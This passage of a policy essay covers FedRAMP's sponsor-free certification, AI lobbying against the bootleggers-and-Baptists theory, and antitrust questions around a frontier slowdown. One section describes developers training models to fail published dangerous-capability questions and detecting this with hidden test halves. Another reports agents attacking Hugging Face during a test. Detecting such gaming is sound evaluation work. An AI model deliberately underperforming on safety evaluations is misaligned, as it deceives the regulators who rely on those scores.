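Companies can now apply for most classes without an agency sponsor. This change probably helped small vendors more than any other, though it has little to do with software. Four of the providers GAO surveyed, two of them small, had struggled to find a sponsor because agencies wanted their products but not the work of sponsoring them. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap* credits the change with bringing in makers of compliance software, who submitted the largest share of the 26 applications to the first pilot.

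FedRAMP also opened an entry tier, Class A, in August 2026. Applicants need a recent independent security audit or a completed readiness report, and once they have a federal customer, they must start moving to a higher class within 12 months, according to FedRAMP (2026). This is similar to the on-ramp for newly listed companies, except that the period begins with the first sale. Seven products had the certificate by early November. Elevate's *FedRAMP for SaaS Startups*, a guide from a consultancy that sells help with these applications, warns that staying certified for years costs more than getting certified.

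Large companies have gained too. Google and OpenAI have pilot certificates, and nearly 100 products are in the queue, including some from Anthropic and Cisco. FedRAMP (2018) reported that small businesses made up more than 30% of its providers, but the recent totals do not count them separately, so we can't tell from them whether that share has risen.

Even a rise would be hard to attribute to automation, because the sponsor rule ended at the same time. In August 2026 FedRAMP also let a limited group of companies use the older process without a sponsor, and comparing the two routes might help separate the effects. If small firms did equally well on both, the sponsor rule was probably the main barrier.

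To get this kind of evidence about AI developers, a licensor would need to count how many small developers started training, applied for a license and reached the market before and after a tool appeared, and compare them with similar firms that the tool did not help. The figures for Inspect, AI Verify and 20x measure activity rather than how many developers enter the market, so the claim that open tools bring in new AI developers still depends on the reasoning about fixed costs.

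### Training to the test

A developer can train its model on a public test deliberately, or by accident because the questions have spread to web pages used for training. If the test measures dangerous abilities, the developer may be tempted to make the model do *badly* by training it to fail the published questions about pathogens while it still answers similar ones.

Hidden test questions can reveal whether a model was trained to do well on the public ones, or to do badly on them when they test for a dangerous ability. The regulator writes one pool of questions, publishes a random half and keeps the rest secret. Suppose a model scores 85% on the public half and 60% on 100 hidden questions. Because the split was random, the hidden questions can't be systematically harder, and chance typically moves the lower score by about five points. A 25-point gap therefore almost certainly means that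 the model had seen the public questions. For a dangerous ability, the warning sign is a much higher score on the hidden half.

But a developer that runs the hidden test on its own computers sees every question, so someone else has to run it. That brings back the cost of an outside evaluator, which the free tool was supposed to reduce. The regulator could limit that cost by letting developers use the public half of the test during training and by paying for one hidden test before release. It should also replace the hidden questions often, so that frequent applicants do not learn what the questions cover.

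### Box-ticking and the leaders' methods

Templates can encourage companies to fill in forms instead of reducing risks. The ProPublica article *Federal Cyber Experts Thought Microsoft's Cloud Was "a Pile of Shit"* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) found that FedRAMP had approved a large Microsoft product although the company could not fully explain how it protected sensitive data. Reviewers had noticed the gap and complained about the documentation before the programme approved the product. No form would have prevented that decision, so the case is weaker evidence against templates than it seems.

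FedRAMP (2026), describing its own programme, says that 20x frees security teams from "the tyranny of checkbox compliance" because companies choose how to demonstrate their security. This freedom also caused problems. Submissions to the first pilot ranged from excellent to "terribly confusing", and assessors in the second were unsure how deeply to test. Reviews went faster when the files had a consistent format.

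A compulsory template can also raise costs. One provider told GAO that it had to write entirely new security documents because FedRAMP required its own forms. The best compromise is probably to standardize the format of a filing but leave the method open, and to accept a template as one way to comply.

That would also weaken the fair objection that common tools spread the incumbents' methods. METR's template draws partly on the published policies of leading companies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds capability thresholds in nine of these policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It also notes that xAI and the start-up Magic, unlike most others, rely heavily on numerical benchmarks. Benchmarks may be cheaper for a small team, but a newcomer that copied the majority might never consider them.

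Outside maintainers such as METR and AISI reduce this risk because they don't sell models. The AI Verify Foundation is less independent, because its initial leading members included Google, Microsoft and IBM. Even a public programme can favour organised industry. FedRAMP promised trade associations that actively support it "priority access" to its director. An open licence lets critics publish a rival version, but that version helps an entrant only if the regulator accepts it.

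### Paying for upkeep

Compliance tools need funding after launch to stay up to date. FedRAMP corrected its new data formats within three weeks of publishing them, and Anthropic has issued five versions of its safety policy since METR's November 2025 update, according to METR's *Published company policies*. A small developer that relies on an outdated template may be worse off than one that hired a lawyer.

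FedRAMP's budget shrank just as it began to rebuild, and it started the 2026 fiscal year with nearly ten full-time posts unfilled. A government shutdown then stopped its meetings with applicants for six weeks, which delayed the remaining pilot reviews. Companies with automated evidence therefore still had to wait for FedRAMP staff.

A levy on large developers would provide steadier funding than a yearly appropriation. If maintaining a common test cost $3 million a year, six companies would each pay $500,000, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for any company with sales above $500 million. The companies would probably ask for a say in the test in return. Legislators could deny them one by setting the levy in law and giving the money to a maintainer that the companies do not appoint.

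## What AI companies lobbied for: testing the bootleggers-and-Baptists argument

Many critics suspect that the leading AI companies support safety rules in order to keep rivals out. In Bruce Yandle's terms, the companies would be the bootleggers and the safety campaigners the Baptists. AI companies have taken positions on enough bills since 2023 to test this theory against what they asked for.

### What a firm that wanted to exclude rivals would do

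A company trying to use safety rules against its rivals would favour broad coverage, because rules burden only the firms they cover. It would oppose exemptions for small developers and rules that bind only the leading companies, since both would spare firms it wants to hold back, and the latter would also raise its own costs.

Confirming the last prediction would be weak evidence on its own, because a leading company that only dislikes paying for compliance would oppose the same rules. The table compares both kinds of company with one that sincerely fears the most capable models.

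| Proposal | Firm that wants to exclude rivals | Leading firm that wants to avoid costs | Firm that fears the most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule for every developer | Supports | Opposes | Supports only if small developers are dangerous too |
| Exemption for small developers | Opposes | Doesn't mind | Accepts if their models are weak |
| Rule for the leaders alone | Opposes | Opposes | Supports |

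The theory would therefore gain support if a leading company opposed an exemption or asked for a lower threshold. A request for a higher threshold would weaken it, as would support for a law that covered the company but not its competitors.

A ten-person start-up seldom threatens a leading developer, but a challenger with a billion dollars might. A leader that feared such a challenger could still support exempting smaller firms, as long as the threshold was low enough that the duties applied to the challenger. Support for small-firm exemptions is therefore good evidence that a company isn't trying to exclude small firms, but much weaker evidence that it isn't trying to slow down its nearest rivals.

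### Licensing and the EU, 2022–25

People who accuse AI companies of seeking regulation to limit competition usually start with Sam Altman's Senate testimony in May 2023. He proposed an agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then the strongest public model, two months earlier, so its competitors would have had to catch up while regulated by the new agency. But Altman also told the senators that he did not want to slow down start-ups or open-source projects, and that the pressure should fall on companies such as OpenAI and Google. This position fits an attempt to hinder Google about as well as it fits sincere concern, and better than it fits an attempt to hinder small firms.

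Microsoft, OpenAI's main investor, went further that month. *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) notes that Microsoft's 2023 blueprint proposed licences for deploying powerful models and for the data centres that train them. Under this plan, a start-up without a licensed data centre would have had to rent one from Microsoft, which owns data centres, or from another licence holder. Of all the 2023 proposals, this one comes closest to the control over entry that Stigler expected industries to seek.

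Cohere, which sells models to businesses, made the capture argument to the Senate that October. Cohere's *U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023) calls the focus on existential fear "a convenient distraction for incumbents" and asks for duties proportional to a firm's scale and sophistication. It also asks for two measures that Cohere would have profited from: tax credits for businesses that buy AI from newer companies, and agency purchases from a wider range of developers.

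OpenAI's lobbying in Europe does not fit the exclusion theory well. In September 2022 it sent EU officials a white paper, published by Time magazine the following June, that argued against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the AI Act. Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, asking for the strictest duties to fall on companies that put a model to a high-risk use instead of on those that built it. This would have moved costs from a few large developers to many smaller firms, but those firms were mostly the developers' customers. A company that wanted to exclude rival developers would have asked for strict duties on all developers, including itself.

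New entrants also lobbied. In late 2023 the French start-up Mistral pressed its government to resist binding duties on general-purpose models, and France, Germany and Italy then argued for self-regulation. A few months later Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which annoyed members of the European Parliament who had heard that lighter rules would protect Europe's independence from American companies. In 2025 Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Act's voluntary Code of Practice, but Meta refused.

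By then Altman had changed position. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. OpenAI gave up on licensing surprisingly easily for a company that saw it as a valuable barrier to entry. The theory could still hold if OpenAI stopped asking for a licence because the Trump administration had made it hopeless. But OpenAI did not spend those two years trying to bring small developers under a licence.

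### The fight over the state laws, 2024–26

California's SB 1047 was a good test of the argument because it covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed it. OpenAI argued in an August 2024 letter that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that Congress should regulate the risks of these models instead. Meta objected that developers of open models can't control what others do with them. The venture capital firm a16z also opposed the bill, although almost all the start-ups it funded were far below the cost threshold.

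Leading companies would oppose a rule of this kind if they wanted to exclude competitors, but also if they simply wanted to avoid costs. The letters fit the second explanation better, because none of the three companies asked California to extend the bill to smaller developers, which a firm seeking a barrier to entry should have wanted.

Anthropic took a middle position. In July 2024 it offered to support the bill if legislators dropped a proposed state agency and relied mainly on penalties after harm occurred. After amendments, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to the governor that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Anthropic's revenue that year was under $1 billion, a tiny fraction of Google's, so any fixed cost would have taken a far larger share of Anthropic's revenue. It also asked legislators to drop the agency, which a would-be monopolist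 might later have captured. Elon Musk also supported the bill, although his company xAI was barely a year old and would soon have been covered.

Anthropic again gave its support a year later, to SB 53, in September 2025. Its revenue was by then well above the law's $500 million threshold, while the newest laboratories had almost no sales. It backed a rule that placed duties on itself and spared several possible challengers, which is close to the opposite of what the bootleggers-and-Baptists theory predicts.

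OpenAI's position on SB 53 deserves more suspicion than its outright opposition to SB 1047. In August 2025 it asked California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code or had a testing agreement with a federal agency. This would have spared companies duplicate work, but OpenAI already had such an agreement, and a newcomer might have had trouble getting one. The request would therefore have helped established firms most, whatever OpenAI intended.

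In June 2025, Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, complained that the fines in New York's RAISE Act posed a risk to smaller companies. The bill's sponsor replied that it did not apply to smaller companies. When the governor approved the law that December, Anthropic and OpenAI both welcomed it and called for a federal standard.

The leading companies disagreed most clearly about whether Congress should override the states. In mid-2025 Amodei opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and wanted a federal transparency standard instead. Reason, a libertarian magazine, criticised his position. That December, Congress left a similar override out of the annual defence bill. Insurance Journal (2025) describes this as a setback for Meta, OpenAI, Google and a16z, which had argued for a federal standard that would replace state rules.

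A single national standard would help small developers that would otherwise need lawyers in many states. But the frontier laws of California and New York already exempted most small developers, so removing those two laws would have helped the leading AI companies more.

### Sacks's charge and the election money

David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, made the best-known accusation in October 2025. Replying on X to an essay by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark about his fear of the technology, Sacks wrote that the company was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state laws that he said was damaging start-ups.

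Amodei answered a week later that harming start-ups made no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and that SB 53 exempted companies with revenue below $500 million. The exemption is a strong reply to what Sacks wrote, because he had accused the company of damaging start-ups. The argument about customers is weaker, because a company can want many start-ups to build products such as accounting tools on its model and still want none to compete with it by training their own frontier models.

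Most of the campaign money went to opponents of state AI regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund that wanted a light national framework in place of state laws, raised about $125 million in 2025. Its main backers were a16z and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave as a private individual. By February 2026 Meta had put another $65 million into its own funds. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. On these early figures, the opponents of state regulation had more than nine times what Anthropic gave, though Public First Action had other donors.

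Most of the large companies that spent money lobbying on frontier rules tried to stop them. If the rules mainly helped incumbents against competitors, one would expect incumbents to have lobbied for them. Sacks's accusation can still be true of one company, but it is wrong about most of these companies before autumn 2026.

### Where Anthropic drew the line in 2026

Anthropic's proposed federal law of June 2026 goes well beyond disclosure, so its scope is a harder test than SB 53's. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists four companies that the law would cover (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI) and possibly Meta as a fifth. Anthropic had also raised its suggested revenue threshold fivefold in a year. Both facts are evidence that Anthropic was not trying to burden small developers.

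They are much weaker evidence about large rivals, because the framework's research-spending test would also cover a well-funded challenger. Someone would include such a test whether they wanted to hamper the nearest competitors or thought those competitors were about to build dangerous models. A request to exempt models already on sale would be more revealing, because it would protect the leaders without improving safety.

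Companies' positions on open-weight models, which help challengers win users, are further evidence on the exclusion theory. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the biggest AI companies except Anthropic signed a letter in July supporting such models. The letter came from Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells chips to anyone who runs these models. Anthropic's absence is consistent with the exclusion theory, but also with a genuine safety concern, since nobody can recall an open model after its release. The other leading companies' signatures count more clearly against the theory, because a company trying to close the market would be unlikely to endorse its competitors' best way to enter it.

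### The call to slow down

In September 2026 the debate moved from who should obey safety rules to how fast leading companies should advance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He pointed out that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked the platform Hugging Face during a test that summer. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

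Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, as banks do with some supervisors. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way. Third, democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing would not mean halting training, and that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

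Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk had responded favourably. He also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. According to Pielemeier and colleagues, OpenAI's policy agenda was more cautious. OpenAI wanted a stronger federal testing centre, but its agenda did not address whether that centre could stop a release.

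Amodei moved towards legislation in November. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing of the frontier. Amodei acknowledged a tension in Anthropic's strategy, because the company influences others most when it leads, but its lead also speeds up the whole field.

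### How a slowdown can fix the ranking

An agreement among the leaders could protect their positions even if it exempted every small developer. Suppose the leading lab scores 100 on a capability index and the second lab scores 95. The leader gains 20 points a year and the second lab gains 30, so the second lab catches up in six months. If both agree to limit their gains to 10 points a year, the leader stays five points ahead for as long as the agreement lasts.

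An exempt developer that starts at 40 and gains 25 points a year would need 12 years to reach the leader without the agreement, but only four with it, because the agreement slows the leader. So the exemption is worth something. But a safety agreement would not let an exempt company pass the frontier, since that would defeat the agreement's purpose. If the speed limit applied to any developer within 10% of the leader, the newcomer would come within that range after about three years and then stay about 13 points behind, so it could catch up with the pack but never overtake the leader.

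Slowing down could also raise profits. Suppose each new model costs $5 billion to develop and earns $2 billion a month for the four months until the next one replaces it. That leaves $3 billion every four months, or $9 billion a year. If all companies release models every eight months instead, each model earns $16 billion and leaves $11 billion, or $16.5 billion a year. The extra $7.5 billion is money the company would otherwise have spent on development to keep up with competitors. Customers might pay less for an ageing model, which would reduce the gain. A company could get this gain only if its competitors slowed down too.

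A common ceiling would have the opposite effect on the ranking from a speed limit, because it would let the second lab draw level with the leader. If no lab could go beyond 120 until evaluators were satisfied, the second lab would reach 120 in ten months and the leader in twelve, and both would have to wait there. A leader that cared mainly about its position should therefore prefer a speed limit to a ceiling.

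Amodei's proposal calls for limits on the rate of progress and for companies to wait until outside evaluators confirm that their safeguards work. He wrote that pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics can reasonably read this as an admission that the leading companies would stay ahead. But no leading company would volunteer for a plan that made it lose its lead, so a sincere proposal would probably have to include the same promise.

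### The antitrust exemption

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree on how much they will produce or how fast they will improve their products, so the companies wanted legal protection for a coordinated slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, they approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption, which the administration dismissed as "moat-digging". *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrower exemption in the annual defence bill earlier in the year.

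Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a separate bill in July, two months before Amodei's essay. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) presented the bill as a narrow measure that would let American companies defend themselves jointly against China while keeping existing protections against price-fixing and monopolisation.

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) is broader than that description. One exemption lets companies share information and help each other with listed security risks, such as biological weapons, attacks on infrastructure and loss of control over an AI system. Another lets them agree to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI to reduce those risks. They must first send the Justice Department written notice of the risk and the planned restriction, but they don't need its approval.

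The bill contains some real safeguards. If someone sues, the companies must prove that they acted in good faith and solely to reduce the risk, with no more than an "insubstantial" part of the action serving any other purpose. The attorney general can ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies fail to prove this, or if the agreement would probably increase AI security risks overall.

Other provisions would worry a competitor. The bill expressly states that information sharing does not permit companies to fix prices, divide up markets or organise boycotts, but it includes no such statement about agreements to slow down. A court might reach the same result through the exclusive-purpose test, because a deal to divide up customers could hardly have safety as its only aim. But if the companies proved that safety was their only aim, harm to competition alone would not be a ground for stopping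 them. The notices would also be secret, so a small developer might never learn that its larger rivals had agreed to hold something back.

Sharing information about misuse can also affect entrants, though less obviously. The bill's definition of unauthorised access includes distillation, the systematic querying of a model to copy its abilities, which lets a small developer catch up cheaply. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for an exemption partly because American companies are not cooperating to stop Chinese laboratories from doing this. The same cooperation could identify an American start-up that queries several models heavily for ordinary reasons. The bar on boycotts gives that start-up some protection if the companies then cut it off together.

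The slowdown exemption has no size threshold, expiry date or scheduled review. Legislators could add a two-year sunset clause, require each notice to be published with sensitive details removed, and extend the ban on dividing markets to slowdown agreements. These changes would place very little burden on companies that agree to slow down in good faith.

### What Cohere, Meta and the antitrust writers object to

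Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, replied to the pacing plan in September with *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* He accepts that AI needs guardrails but describes the plan as a cartel in which a few dominant companies would write the rules and decide how fast the technology progresses. He cites two precedents. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission designated three firms as recognised credit-rating agencies and never published criteria for others to join them. Twenty-five years later there were still only three, and they went on to give top ratings to bad mortgage securities. In 1985 European carmakers won an antitrust waiver by arguing that cars were too complex and dangerous for anyone to sell and repair without restriction.

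The rating agencies show what can go wrong with outside evaluators. The companies they graded paid them, and a regulator's unpublished standard kept competitors out. Congress created an open registration process in 2006, but the same three agencies still issue the great majority of ratings, so opening a market late may not undo the incumbents' lead. The agencies are a poorer comparison for the slowdown, because they never agreed to restrict anything. The carmakers' waiver is a closer one, because the carmakers used a safety argument to get permission to restrain competition.

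Cohere's own interest is unclear. In the example above, exempt developers catch up faster when the leaders slow down, so a smaller company should welcome the agreement if it trusts the exemption. Gomez may doubt that the exemption would last, or he may expect banks and telephone companies to demand whatever standard the leaders had agreed on. He may also object on principle.

Meta refused to take part. In *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg had already rejected the idea that AI is so dangerous that only "an extreme concentration of power" can make it safe. In September he said that each company was responsible for its own technology, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports his view that competition would push companies to make their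 models safe. Customers do punish products that fail them, but competition does little to protect people whom an attacker might harm with a model they never bought. Amodei's argument is mainly about those people.

Meta has a commercial reason to object as well. Its models were behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and it had spent heavily to catch up, so an agreement that fixed the ranking of the leading companies would hurt it. Meta proposed instead to give the government partly trained models and technical staff while training continued. Pielemeier and colleagues, who describe the proposal, found no mention of outside audits. A start-up could not lend engineers to the government as easily as a company of Meta's size.

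Zuckerberg also cited legal liability, and a lawsuit soon made this look prudent. Constantin (2026) observes in *Zuckerberg's AI dissent is now an antitrust defence* that plaintiffs were making his argument against four of his rivals. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that the companies coordinated to slow development and may have harmed paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will need evidence that the companies committed themselves to something, because public support for a proposal is not in itself an agreement.

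Some critics want regulation but oppose the exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for it "a ruse" and propose a different structure for safety talks. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks President Trump is foolish to reject regulation but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. In April, before the pacing debate, a16z (2026) told antitrust officials that rivals should be free to cooperate on testing and share information about misuse, but that exchanges about future output and innovation plans should remain "highly suspect". This distinction is sensible and would make the slowdown suspect, though a16z has money in companies that hope to overtake the leaders.

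### Does the danger justify it?

Defenders of pacing can accept nearly all of the ranking argument and still support pacing. If the most capable models are the dangerous ones, the companies that build them have to slow down, and they may agree to do so only if their ranking stays stable. Similarly, an arms treaty can be legitimate even if it leaves the largest powers ahead.

Whether the slowdown is worthwhile depends on the size of the risk. Suppose it costs customers $5 billion a year in lost competition, and the attack it is meant to prevent would cause $300 billion in damage. The slowdown breaks even if it cuts the yearly probability of the attack by about 1.7 percentage points. Someone who shares Amodei's fears about the coming year would expect a bigger reduction, while someone who thinks such an attack has a one-in-a-thousand chance would reject the slowdown. Slower progress in medicine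 would weaken the case for it, but risks to human survival would strengthen the case far more.

Even if the risk is large, the companies need not set the pace themselves. If Congress imposed the speed limit and a regulator enforced it, the companies would not need a private agreement or an exemption for one. The limit might still freeze the companies' ranking, but the public could see it, challengers could contest it, and officials could choose a ceiling instead. Amodei's November proposal moves in this direction, so the cartel charge is weaker against it than against the September plan. The remaining argument for a private agreement is that it could be made sooner, since Congress had still not acted and Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months.

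### Leaders that want rules and leaders that fight them

By late 2026 the large developers disagreed too much for a single theory of "Big AI" to describe them. Anthropic wanted an agency that could block a model. Google preferred FARO, an industry-funded body it had proposed, and Meta rejected any review before release. Each position suits the company that holds it. Google would probably have a seat on FARO's board, and Meta needs time and freedom to catch up.

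Anthropic's interest is subtler than the one Sacks described. Economists use the term "raising rivals' costs" for when a firm supports a rule that burdens its competitors more than itself. If Anthropic already spends $200 million a year on safety practices and a competitor of the same size spends $100 million, a law requiring $200 million adds nothing to Anthropic's costs and $100 million to the competitor's. This version of the theory is consistent with the lobbying record because it applies to large rivals and works even if the law exempts small firms. Amodei's second essay describes a voluntary form of it, in which job candidates, and sometimes customers, reward responsible companies until the others copy them.

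But a company that believed the practices were necessary, and did not want to lose business by following them, would behave the same way. Yandle's Baptists also wanted the Sunday closing rule to apply to everyone else. Public letters aren't enough to tell the two motives apart, and they leave out what companies say in private or through trade associations. The antitrust lawsuit might produce better evidence, since the plaintiffs could obtain internal messages about why the companies wanted to slow down and which competitors they had in mind.
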